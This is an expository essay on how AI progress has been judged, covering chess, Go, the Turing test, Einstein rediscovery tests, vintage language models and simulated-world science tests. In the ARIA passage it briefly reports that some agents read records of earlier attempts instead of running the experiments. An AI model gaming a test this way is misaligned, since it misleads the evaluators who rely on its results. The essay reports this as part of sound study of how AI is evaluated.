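As computers came close to mastering chess, attention turned to Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A Go player has around 250 legal moves at a typical turn, against about 35 in chess, so the number of possible continuations grows much faster. A formula for who is ahead is also hard to write. People thought strong players relied on intuition and even a sense of beauty. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. The newspaper added that beating a Go champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing", as Smithsonian Magazine recalls. David Fotland, who wrote a leading Go program, made a more modest claim in The Kurzweil Library's *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (2002). He said that writing a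 strong Go program would teach researchers more about making computers think like people than writing a strong chess program would.

In March 2016, nineteen years after the hundred-year forecast, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, by four games to one. The next year it beat Ke Jie, who, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, had been ranked first in the world for two years.

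AlphaGo searched ahead, as Deep Blue did, but it had learned where to search. Its developers first trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could often predict the next move. They then had the program play against versions of itself and adjusted the network to favour moves that led to wins. They used games from this self-play to train a second network to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, the first network was used to pick out a handful of promising moves, and the second to help evaluate where they led. This was much closer to the selective search Simon had expected than Deep Blue's approach was.

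The best-known result of this method is move 37 of the second game against Lee. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge at a stage when professionals normally play on the third or fourth. Some commentators took it for a mistake, but it turned out to be a strong move. The network trained on human games estimated the chance of a person playing it at about 1 in 10,000, so AlphaGo chose it through its own search and self-play rather than by imitating people. The move was creative if creativity means producing something new and good. But it is easy to exaggerate, because the rules defined winning exactly and AlphaGo could quickly play millions of practice games. People who invent scientific theories or styles of painting usually have neither advantage.

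Like Deep Blue, AlphaGo had no abilities outside its game. Even at Go, programs like it were less reliable than their results suggested. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that uses similar methods and normally beats any human. He slowly encircled a group of its stones while distracting it with moves elsewhere on the board. Researchers had discovered this plan by training another program to look for weaknesses. A good human player would have seen the danger, but KataGo did not react until it was too late.

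The newspaper's expectation was therefore wrong, but Fotland's had some merit. Within two years of the match, DeepMind had used a simplified version of the method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, starting from only their rules. Each trained network still played a single game, but the engineers no longer needed grandmasters to help them write a formula. Deep Blue's special chips had no similar later use. So a milestone can be a good sign that a method will spread to other problems, even when the system that reached it can't do anything else.

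### The Turing test

Conversation seems a much better test of general ability than a board game, because people can talk about anything. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague. In the usual version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, which both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing expected interrogators to ask for a sonnet, set a sum or pose a chess problem. He forecast that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

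For decades, contests based on this idea mostly rewarded evasion. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded a third of the judges at a London event that it was human, and the organizers announced that it had passed. It posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for bad English and gaps in its knowledge.

The first convincing pass of the Turing test came in 2025, in an experiment whose full results appeared a year later. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 online workers. Each took part in eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator conversed with a person and a machine on a split screen for five minutes, then chose which was human. A machine indistinguishable from a person would be chosen half the time. To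 check that interrogators were paying attention, some rounds used ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two sets of instructions. In the short one, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they included background such as recent news. In the longer one, they added the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

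| Machine witness | Length of conversation | Share of rounds in which interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
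| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be human more often than the real people it competed against. The 15-minute rounds, which used 205 new participants, answered the objection that five minutes is too short. The table also shows that Turing's own forecast set a low standard. It required only that interrogators be wrong at least 30% of the time, which GPT-4.5 achieved even without the persona. ELIZA came close among the online workers, at 27%.

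The interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They usually based their verdicts on a witness's style or the flow of the conversation. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they did not think an AI would be so rude. One of the more reliable signs of a human was not knowing something, so a model had to conceal much of its knowledge to pass. A machine that could do sums and discuss chess would have seemed human in 1950, but by 2025 those abilities were signs of a machine. Benjamin Bergen, one of the two researchers, says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

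Jones and Bergen deny that the models passed through superficial tricks alone. They argue that to reach 50%, a model has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with, and that superficial strengths aren't enough to achieve this, although superficial flaws can make a model fail. This argument is weaker if interrogators judge mainly by style, because a witness with the right style can then beat a real person who has not thought about style, and the human witnesses had no persona to play. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people given the same instructions as GPT-4.5 would have done as well.

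The drop from 73% to 36% also matters because a general system should be able both to work out what acting human requires and to do it. Bergen concludes that the models could act human but were not good at working out how, and a person had to do that part for them.

A fluent 15-minute conversation is still a remarkable achievement, and a system that manages it is far broader than Deep Blue or AlphaGo. But a short chat leaves a lot untested. GPT-5 passed the longer version despite scoring zero for long-term memory storage, which a stranger has no reason to test in 15 minutes. By September 2026 the test had become much less interesting as a measure of the newest systems. When the AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with the proposed tests of general intelligence, its entry for Turing's game cited only evidence from earlier GPT models.

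### Why people chose feats that are hard for people

If Simon and Newell had forecast that a computer would clear a table or recognize a friend in a crowd, nobody would have been impressed, because nearly every adult can do these things. In the chapter *Allen Newell* of her memoir *This Could Be Important*, the historian of AI Pamela McCorduck recalls that the early reasoning programs seemed to confirm a belief as old as Aristotle, that reasoning was "the glory of human intelligence". People who believed this would naturally suppose that a machine that could reason had done the difficult part and that the rest would follow.

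Moravec's paradox contradicts that assumption. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made the machinery for it so efficient that people do not notice using it. Abstract reasoning is more recent. It feels hard because people are not very good at it yet, but it may need relatively little computation.

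Another, more mundane reason is that contests exist only in skills at which people differ. Chess has rankings, rules and a champion because some people play far better than others, and this gave computer scientists a ready-made scale. Nobody ranks people on walking across a cluttered room, because nearly everyone can do it. Most of the scales available to researchers who wanted to measure machines had therefore been built to separate people from each other, and left out the abilities nearly all people share.

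The paradox is a tendency with exceptions. Many tasks, such as adding two small numbers, are easy for both people and machines, and many others are hard for both, but people rarely mention these. Recognizing faces and transcribing speech used to be standard examples of tasks that are hard for machines, and phones now do both. The paradox doesn't predict which ability machines will gain next, but it does explain why a machine's success at something hard for people was such a poor guide to whether it could do tasks that people find easy.

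### Whether critics move the goalposts

People who follow AI often complain that an achievement stops counting as intelligence as soon as a machine manages it, a pattern they call the AI effect. Tesler's theorem is usually quoted as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", but in *CV* the computer scientist Larry Tesler gives his words from about 1970 as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was making a more serious accusation, that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so whatever a machine or an animal can do has to be something else.

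McCorduck, quoted in Wikipedia's *AI effect*, described a milder version, in which successful AI programs became part of whatever field they were useful in and AI researchers were left with the problems they had not yet solved. That would make AI look like a failure even if nobody was prejudiced.

Hofstadter's change of view is the best evidence for the accusation. In 1979 he considered chess a creative pursuit comparable to music and literature. In 1996 he told the New York Times, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He now said music and writing were loftier because they required a soul. In the same article Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go, or filling in a tax form without getting audited.

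But a result can be a good reason to change one's mind about a test. Before Deep Blue, a reasonable person might have thought that hardly any narrow system could beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue's win showed that the test's false positive rate was higher than it had seemed. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* makes the same point with calculators. People need their minds to do arithmetic, but when a calculator does it, they conclude that arithmetic can be done without a mind, not that the calculator has one.

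A critic who dismisses a machine's win may be prejudiced or may be making an honest correction, and the words can be the same in both cases. One way to tell is to check what the critic said before the win. Anyone can find a reason to dismiss a result once it is known, but a reason given in advance could have turned out not to apply.

The philosopher John Searle does well by this standard because he did not move the goalposts. When he dismissed Deep Blue in 1996, he argued that chess is a game of perfect information, so a machine can in principle calculate the best move in each position, and that human intelligence requires consciousness. He had held the second view since at least 1980, when he imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols, without understanding a word. But no behaviour could satisfy him, so his position does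 not help an observer judge which tests are better than others or predict what a system will be able to do next.

Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, has a more mixed record. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, and in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that a good chess player sees the whole position and "zeroes in" on the part that matters, and only then starts "counting out" particular moves. Dreyfus thought programs could only count out, and that the number of possibilities would overwhelm them. He also mocked the chess programs of the day, and AI researchers were delighted when one called Mac Hack beat him in 1967.

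Dreyfus's argument partly held up. Decades before Deep Blue, he had described how a machine might play chess without the human ability that people wanted to detect, so his admirers could discount the computer's victory without a new argument. But he badly underestimated how well machines could play by counting out moves on faster hardware. He also placed translation and the recognition of distorted patterns beyond the reach of programs that follow explicit rules. Computers now do both well, but by learning from examples, an approach he was not attacking. Their success therefore supports his criticism of hand-written rules, though it refutes anyone who used that criticism to argue that machines would never do these tasks.

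Doubts about the Turing test are as old as the first chatbots. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, reported in 1966 that some users were hard to convince that it was not human, even though it mostly turned their own statements into questions. The objection that people are too easily fooled for the test to measure intelligence therefore came almost sixty years before a program passed the test. Tim Maudlin's look-up table argument goes back at least to the philosopher Ned Block, who used it against the test in 1981.

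Hofstadter fails this check, since what he said in advance implied the opposite. He openly admitted his mistake, and his new view of chess was correct. It would still be sensible to give less weight to his next claim, that art requires a soul, because he had been just as sure about chess. He has been more consistent about what he wanted from the field. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he says that Deep Blue's good play reveals nothing about how people play chess. His objection is to the purpose of the research, so it would hold however well the machine played.

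An objection raised after a machine reaches a milestone can still be sound. Davis asked his questions about bishops and checkmate after Deep Blue had begun to win games against Kasparov, but anyone could verify that the program had no way to answer them. Evidence of what a system can't do is just as good when someone collects it late. The timing matters most when a critic offers only a new definition of intelligence.

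The same check applies to enthusiasts. In 1997, a win at Go was expected to show that AI was becoming as good as human intelligence. When AlphaGo won, most of its admirers praised its moves but did not claim that it had anything like a human range of abilities. They had quietly lowered their estimate of what Go could prove, as Hofstadter had with chess, and nobody accused them of moving the goalposts.

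## Experiments that ask AI to rediscover relativity

Demis Hassabis, whose company built AlphaGo, thinks an AGI should be able to do more than find a new move in an existing game, as AlphaGo did with move 37. He has asked whether an AI system could invent a game as good as Go, or come up with relativity using only the information Einstein had. Current systems are good at solving problems that people have already stated, and he wants to know whether they can also produce their own hypotheses.

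### Two cutoff dates and a board game

In India in February 2026, Hassabis suggested training a system only on what people knew up to 1911. The system would pass if it arrived at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he offered this "Einstein Test" as a sign of true AGI. In a variant, the training data stops at 1901 and the system has to find special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, discusses this variant at length.

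Special relativity starts from two principles: the laws of physics are the same for everyone who moves at a steady speed, and light travels at the same speed whoever measures it. It follows that moving clocks run slow, and that two observers can disagree about whether two events happened at the same time. General relativity extends the theory to acceleration and gravity, and describes gravity as a curvature of space and time instead of a force.

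By 1901 physicists had the main puzzle that special relativity would solve. They thought light waves travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, but in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz defended the ether theory by proposing that objects shrink in the direction they move through the ether, by just enough to hide the effect. A model with a 1901 cutoff would have both the puzzle and Lorentz's respected solution in its training data, and would have to reject that solution to arrive at special relativity.

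The training data of a model with a 1911 cutoff would include special relativity and Einstein's first steps beyond it. In 1907 he realized that a person in free fall feels no gravity, and concluded that someone inside a small closed room cannot distinguish gravity from acceleration. He wrote about this idea, which physicists call the equivalence principle, in a review article that year.

| Step toward general relativity | When Einstein took it | In a complete archive to the end of 1911? |
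|---|---|---|
| Seeing that Newton's gravity does not fit special relativity | 1907 | Yes |
| The equivalence principle | 1907 | Yes |
| Predicting that gravity slows clocks and bends light | 1907–1911 | Yes |
| Describing gravity as curved geometry | 1912–1913 | No |
| Explaining the anomaly in Mercury's orbit | November 1915 | No |
| The final equations | November 1915 | No |

The 1911 version gives the system the insight that Einstein called the happiest thought of his life, so it mostly tests whether the system can turn that insight into a finished theory. That was still very hard for Einstein, who needed four more years and the help of the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. In 1913 the two considered nearly the right equations and wrongly discarded them. Testing for the original insight would require an earlier cutoff.

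The Go test needs no cutoff because it has no single right answer for a model to memorize, but this also makes it harder to score. A program could play a new game millions of times to check that the first player doesn't always win and that stronger players keep beating weaker ones. Only people can find out whether they would want to spend their lives studying the game, and with Go that took centuries.

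### A protocol with referees

Hassabis did not specify a procedure for his idea, but David Benrimoh of McGill University, David Harel of the Weizmann Institute and three colleagues published one in May 2026. Developers first submit their system's design and training plan. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough that the developers have not seen in advance. The committee assembles all the knowledge available before that breakthrough, and the system trains on this collection and may consult it during the test. The testers make sure it has no other source of information, apart from any physical simulations the committee allows.

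The testers then tell the system which problems scientists of the time were trying to solve, without hinting at the answer. A second team of experts acts as the system's research assistant. If the system asks for an experiment that scientists had done or could have done at the time, the team supplies the data. If the experiment wasn't possible then, the system can design another, which the team must then carry out. The test ends when the system announces a solution or gives up. The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

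Keeping the discovery secret is the best feature of this design, because it stops a company from building a system specifically to find relativity. Access to experiments is also valuable because the system has to decide what it needs to know, whereas an archive alone would test only what the system can do with other people's results.

Benrimoh, Harel and their colleagues leave future organizers to decide some major questions, including how much time a system should get and how many breakthroughs it must reproduce. The test could also be expensive. Each additional breakthrough needs its own archive and a model trained from scratch on that archive, because nobody has a reliable way to remove knowledge of relativity from a modern model.

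### Language models that know only the past

A few people have started to build the models that such a test would need. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained Machina Mirabilis, a language model with 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He hoped it would come up with quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. According to an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), Hla gave the model descriptions of phenomena that physicists of the period could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. A modern language model judged the answers.

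Machina Mirabilis once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light carries its energy in separate packets, now called photons. But the model did not develop the idea, and most of its answers were wrong. 张 reports that it could produce plausible physical language but usually imitated the phrasing of old texts without understanding how the phenomena were related.

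The answer about pulses is weak evidence even of a flash of insight. Isaac Newton had argued that light consists of particles, so the idea that light comes in separate pieces had been in print for almost two centuries before the cutoff. A model that gives many answers will sometimes produce a sentence that resembles the truth, and a judge familiar with modern physics may overinterpret it. It would help to know how often the model made equally confident but fruitless suggestions.

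A larger model called talkie has 13 billion parameters and a cutoff at the end of 1930. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call such systems "vintage" language models in *Introducing talkie*. The programmer Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, gives the size of its training data as 260 billion tokens of English text. Levine and colleagues cite Hassabis's question about 1911 as one that vintage models might help to answer. talkie itself can't take that test because its training data covers relativity, but it could attempt a discovery from the 1930s or later. Levine and colleagues have begun with easier tests of what it can do beyond its cutoff. They measured how surprising short descriptions of later events are to the model, and checked whether it can write Python, a modern programming language, after seeing a few examples.

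Keeping later knowledge out of talkie was difficult because historical documents sometimes carry the wrong date and digitization adds errors. A library might list a 1950s reprint with a new introduction under the year of the first edition. 张 reports that, as a result, the model could sometimes correctly answer questions about the 1950s.

Modern knowledge can also enter when developers teach the model to hold a conversation. Talkie's developers took many of their examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but they also used one current Claude model to grade its answers and another to write practice conversations with it. Willison quotes them admitting that this inevitably shapes talkie's behaviour. After this training, a smaller version spoke in listicles, the numbered lists common on websites. The developers hope that future vintage models will be good enough to do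 the grading themselves.

Contamination is a more serious problem for the Einstein test than for most benchmarks. Leaking ten answers to a thousand-question exam raises the score by at most one percentage point. The Einstein test has only one answer, and a single page from a physics textbook left in the training data could reveal it.

### Why a small model's failure shows so little

The historical archive is tiny by current standards. Llama 3.1, which passed the Turing test when prompted to adopt a persona, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. That is nearly 60 times as much text as talkie was trained on and nearly 700 times as much as Machina Mirabilis was. Researchers can't close the gap by collecting more text, because the amount written before 1911 is limited and libraries have digitized only part of it.

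A model the size of Hla's, trained on 22 billion tokens of modern text, would very probably fail a university physics exam, even with the textbooks in its training data. So Hla's model was almost certain not to discover relativity, whatever a larger model might do. It would be useful to test vintage models on physics exams from 1900. If a model can't solve problems that ordinary students of its period could, its weakness in basic physics is a simpler explanation for its failure to match Einstein than a lack of creativity.

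The choice of texts matters as well as the amount. The model talkie learned only from English texts. Einstein published in German, and the mathematics of curved spaces that Grossmann found for him had appeared in French around 1900. A model like talkie would lack some of the most important texts even with an earlier cutoff.

Another approach uses a large modern model and disguises the discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as conceptual puzzles without the technical terms and ask the model to reconstruct the solution. This avoids the shortage of old text, but the model may again answer from memory. A physicist would recognize relativity in a story about trains and lanterns, and a model that has read thousands of explanations of it might too.

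### Hints in the question

Testers can give away much of the solution in how they phrase the problem. Hla gave Machina Mirabilis the thought experiment that Einstein used to explain the equivalence principle, in which a person in a closed elevator accelerates through empty space and sees dropped objects fall to the floor. Einstein had to think of this scenario himself, which may be the most difficult step, but the model was given it and asked to draw conclusions.

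Benrimoh, Harel and their colleagues warn against giving this kind of help, but their own example gives some. They suggest that a system looking for special relativity might have to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed time dilation in 1905. It is a prediction of the theory the system is supposed to discover, so asking the system to explain it would tell it that time can slow down.

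Testers could give a system the archive and ask only what is wrong with physics, which would avoid the hints in a narrower question but make the answer hard to compare with history. Physics in 1904 had several unsolved problems, and the system might reasonably choose to work on the radiation from hot objects instead of relativity. It could then make a great discovery and still fail the test because the testers had chosen a different one.

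The history of general relativity suggests that finding the problem was a large part of the achievement. In the autumn of 1915, Einstein hurried to finish because the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same equations. Hilbert was one of the best mathematicians alive, but he joined the search only that year, after Einstein had spent eight years working out what to look for.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, built a 2025 essay around a similar point. He compared current models to excellent students, who answer the questions they are given, and argued that an Einstein asks questions nobody else has thought of or dared to ask. Existing benchmarks consist of questions with known answers, so they reward the student's skill. Wolf wanted tests of whether a model can challenge an assumption in its training data.

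But a language model can produce thousands of odd questions in an hour. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that the hard part is choosing among them. They sort discoveries in physics into three kinds: new solutions or predictions, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks or principles, such as calculus and general relativity. They write that by July 2026, AI had made discoveries of the first two kinds but none of the third.

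They see no fundamental limit on AI creativity, citing evidence such as move 37 and a recent disproof of one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjectures, in which an AI system combined techniques from two fields. They think models instead lack a sense of how much a new idea is likely to yield for the effort of pursuing it. Good physicists rarely write down how they make this judgment, so a model has little to learn it from. Training also pulls models toward whatever most experts believe, while Einstein worked on relativity for a decade before most physicists took an interest in general relativity.

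The shortage of written examples may matter less than it seems, since AlphaGo found move 37 without any. But AlphaGo could learn from who won each game, whereas it may take twenty years to learn whether a research question was worth pursuing. Shalyt and colleagues suggest giving AI systems algebra software in which they can propose a principle, derive its consequences and discard it if it leads to a contradiction. That would give quick feedback on whether a theory is consistent, but much less on whether it is valuable.

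### Worlds with invented laws

Testers can try to avoid the leaks and hints in real history by inventing a world that has no history. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), by the British research funding agency ARIA, describes five simulated worlds that the agency's staff built for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world has about five rules that differ from those on Earth, and three to six instruments for acting on the world or measuring it. The agency keeps the rules secret to keep them out of training data.

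The system under test, which the agency calls Albert, consists of several copies of a language model, each with a different job. One copy makes the first observations. A second proposes hypotheses, some safe and some risky, along with experiments to test them, and a third chooses which to pursue. A fourth runs the experiment, and a fifth condenses the notes when they grow too long. The cycle repeats until the copy in charge submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

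In June 2026 the best results came from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which have since been overtaken. GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini found two. In the causal world Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics, and there were some rules that no model found. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months.

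The scoring was generous. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept the best result, so a model that solved a world in 30% of its attempts would appear to have solved it about 66% of the time. ARIA also didn't penalize wrong rules, so a model could improve its chances by submitting a long list of guesses. GPT and Gemini models marked the results, though people checked many of them.

Agents exploited leaked information here too. In early runs, some looked through the records of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments, so the agency had to seal each run off from the others. The agency also worries that a world built with the help of AI models may suit AI models. In a separate test, Albert had to mix 40 compounds into the best possible material. Letting it write code or remember strategies from earlier attempts helped surprisingly little.

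These results count against the claim that a language model can only find rules it has already seen. But the designers of each world made sure there were rules to find and supplied instruments that could reveal them. A physicist in 1905 had no assurance of either. Einstein's theory also required him to change what he meant by time, while an experiment with five hidden rules may never require a new concept. Invented worlds do let people take the test on equal terms with a model, which relativity doesn't because people have already heard of it. Human scores would show how hard the rules are to find, but the agency gave none.

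### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and the tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits will also learn Newton's law on its own.

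The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It had 109 million parameters and read coordinates instead of words. Its predictions were nearly perfect, scoring above 0.9999 out of a maximum of 1. The researchers then gave it a few correct gravitational forces and trained it to predict the rest. A network that had worked out gravity for itself should have needed very little help, but this one predicted the forces poorly.

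To find out what law the network was using, the researchers ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. In Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and falls with the square of the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One depended on a single mass and did not depend on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses and positions, the same procedure recovered the correct law every time.

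They found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks that almost always predicted legal moves often made mistakes when reconstructing the board, but the boards they produced allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had learned little about the board beyond what their training task required.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that the orbit result depended on how the network was built. The original design divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave the network no initial information about which bins were adjacent. The network never learned an accurate map of space, so it could hardly have worked out a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. Their network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted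 it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a curve to the whole orbit, and it developed internal representations of Newton's forces.

The reply shows that the earlier failure was not a general limit of transformers. It is weaker evidence that a network can discover physics unaided. In Newton's mechanics, what a planet does next depends only on its current position and velocity. By preventing the network from using the planet's earlier path, Liu and colleagues gave it part of what Newton had to discover. They fairly describe the restriction as a simple and general assumption, but they knew to choose it because they already knew the answer. François Chollet would count it as a prior that the developers supplied.

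Both experiments show that accurate prediction is poor evidence of an explanation. That matters for the Einstein test because Newton's theory already predicted almost everything astronomers could measure in 1911.

### Whether a language model can make the jump

Tom Zahavy, who works for Hassabis at Google DeepMind, thinks current language models would fail the test because of a problem that more data won't fix. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) starts from a letter in which Einstein described discovery as a cycle. In this cycle, a scientist jumps from experience to basic assumptions, or axioms, uses logic to derive consequences from them, and checks those consequences against experience.

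Zahavy uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's three kinds of reasoning to identify which part of the cycle is missing. Induction finds a pattern in many examples, deduction works out what follows from given premises, and abduction invents an explanation for something puzzling. Zahavy thinks models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction. He accepts that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, but he calls language models "structurally incapable" of the jump to those assumptions.

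According to The Decoder's summary, *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy means a particular sort of abduction, in which someone forms an explanation that nobody has yet put into words. Einstein had to do this, whereas a doctor who matches symptoms to a known disease is choosing among existing explanations, which models can also do. Zahavy believes that Einstein found his explanation by imagining the physical sensation of falling, and that a system trained on text has no such sensations to draw on.

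His other argument is that a neural network learns by adjusting itself to reduce the difference between its predictions and the facts, and in 1907 there was hardly any difference to reduce. The main known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. Zahavy expects that an AI system trained to reduce error would also have added a planet instead of changing the theory of space and time.

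This argument explains well why a network trained only to predict the motion of planets would not discover general relativity, and the orbit experiments support it. It applies less well to a language model that has finished training. The model's weights no longer change, but it can still reason about what it has read, and it can notice that two theories contradict each other without a prediction error. Zahavy himself thinks a model could find the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light, much as it finds a bug in a program. That conflict and a similar one over gravity prompted Einstein's work on relativity.

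The argument about sensation is also open to doubt. Einstein had never fallen from a roof or accelerated through empty space in an elevator, so he was combining familiar experiences into one he had never had. A language model has read many descriptions of falling. We need experiments to find out whether descriptions are enough, but people sometimes reason very well about things they can't sense. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight as an infant, taught optics at Cambridge in the early 18th century.

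The philosopher Floridi and his co-authors (2025) go further than Zahavy and argue that language models do not perform even ordinary abduction. They say the models' explanations look like abduction because the training texts contain so much human reasoning, and that the models have no way to verify what they produce. They may be right about how the models produce explanations, but passing the Einstein test depends only on whether the resulting theory of gravity is correct.

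Another suggestion is that great scientists want the world to be a certain way. The Ruffian, a newsletter, gives the example of Michael Faraday, whose discovery of the electromagnetic field owed something to his Christian belief that apparently separate forces should have an underlying unity. Convictions like this narrow the search when the data can't. Testers could tell a model to assume that nature is unified and see whether it does better. But they would have to choose the conviction, and the ones that come to mind are those that turned out to be useful.

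Zahavy's remedy is a simulated world where a system can act, for instance by cutting an elevator's cable and observing what happens inside. Shalyt and colleagues also recommend models that learn how the physical world behaves, though mainly to develop physical intuition. If Zahavy is right, a system with such a simulator should find the equivalence principle more often than an equally capable one that has learned only from text. Nobody has published that comparison, so "structurally incapable" is too strong a description for now.

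### What a pass would reward

Thousands of physicists read the same journals as Einstein and did not find relativity, so a system's failure to rediscover it is weak evidence of whether the system matches a typical educated adult. The test fits only Hassabis's more demanding definition of AGI.

A pass would be impressive, but it would not require a general system. Relativity has unusually few principles and can be written in a few lines of mathematics. Engineers could build a program that tries possible symmetries, derives equations from them and discards those that disagree with Newton at low speeds. Such a program might find a theory of gravity without being able to hold a conversation. A narrow program is less likely to pass if the committee chooses the breakthrough in secret, particularly if the options also include evolution and the structure of DNA. A system that rediscovered all three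 would be much harder to dismiss as narrow.

The rule that a solution must be formally equivalent to the original could also let a system pass without making the conceptual change that people associate with Einstein. Lorentz's mature theory uses the same equations as special relativity and predicts the same measurements, but it keeps the ether and a single true time. A system that produced it would have a good claim to have passed, so the referees would have to judge the explanation as well as the equations. According to 张, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the orbit experiment, wants AI theories assessed on their simplicity and how much they explain, as well as on how well they predict.

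Scoring the steps separately would make the test more informative. A system might notice that Newton's gravity conflicts with special relativity but fail to think of the equivalence principle, or it might think of the principle and then struggle with the mathematics, as Einstein did for two years. These failures would reveal different weaknesses, but an all-or-nothing test would score them the same. Far more people could also complete the earlier steps than could develop the whole theory.

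Benrimoh, Harel and their colleagues also propose a version in which a system receives everything known today and has to make a new breakthrough. The material it receives couldn't contain the answer, because nobody would have written it yet. But the experts would have no known answer to compare the result with, so they would have to find out for themselves whether it was true.

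## Open problems solved in mathematics and attempted in physics

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also suggested judging an AI system by whether it makes a breakthrough that nobody has made yet. On 24 September 2025 he was at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer to collect an award. Telecom Live's *Would that be enough to convince you* recounts that his host, Mathias Döpfner, asked about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by bringing in its author, the physicist David Deutsch, live from Oxford.

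Deutsch has long argued that training alone can't produce a mind. Altman asked him to imagine that in a few years a model called GPT-8 had worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would combine general relativity with quantum mechanics. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it…* quotes Altman adding that the model could tell "its story of how it did it", including why it had chosen that problem. Asked whether that would convince him, Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

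### Why Deutsch wants an explanation

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanatory knowledge, an understanding of why things are as they are. Much of what people do with their minds doesn't qualify. In Sana's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he calls adding 357 to 753 mindless because the goal is completely defined beforehand. A gardener, by contrast, keeps revising her idea of what the garden should be while she works on it.

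Deutsch's main example of the opposite of thinking is chess programs. Since Alan Turing designed the first one in 1948, programmers have improved them by increasingly restricting the search to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also choose an interesting move over a winning one, or give up chess and invent another game. Deutsch concludes that an AGI has "no fixed, testable criterion" for what counts as a successful output.

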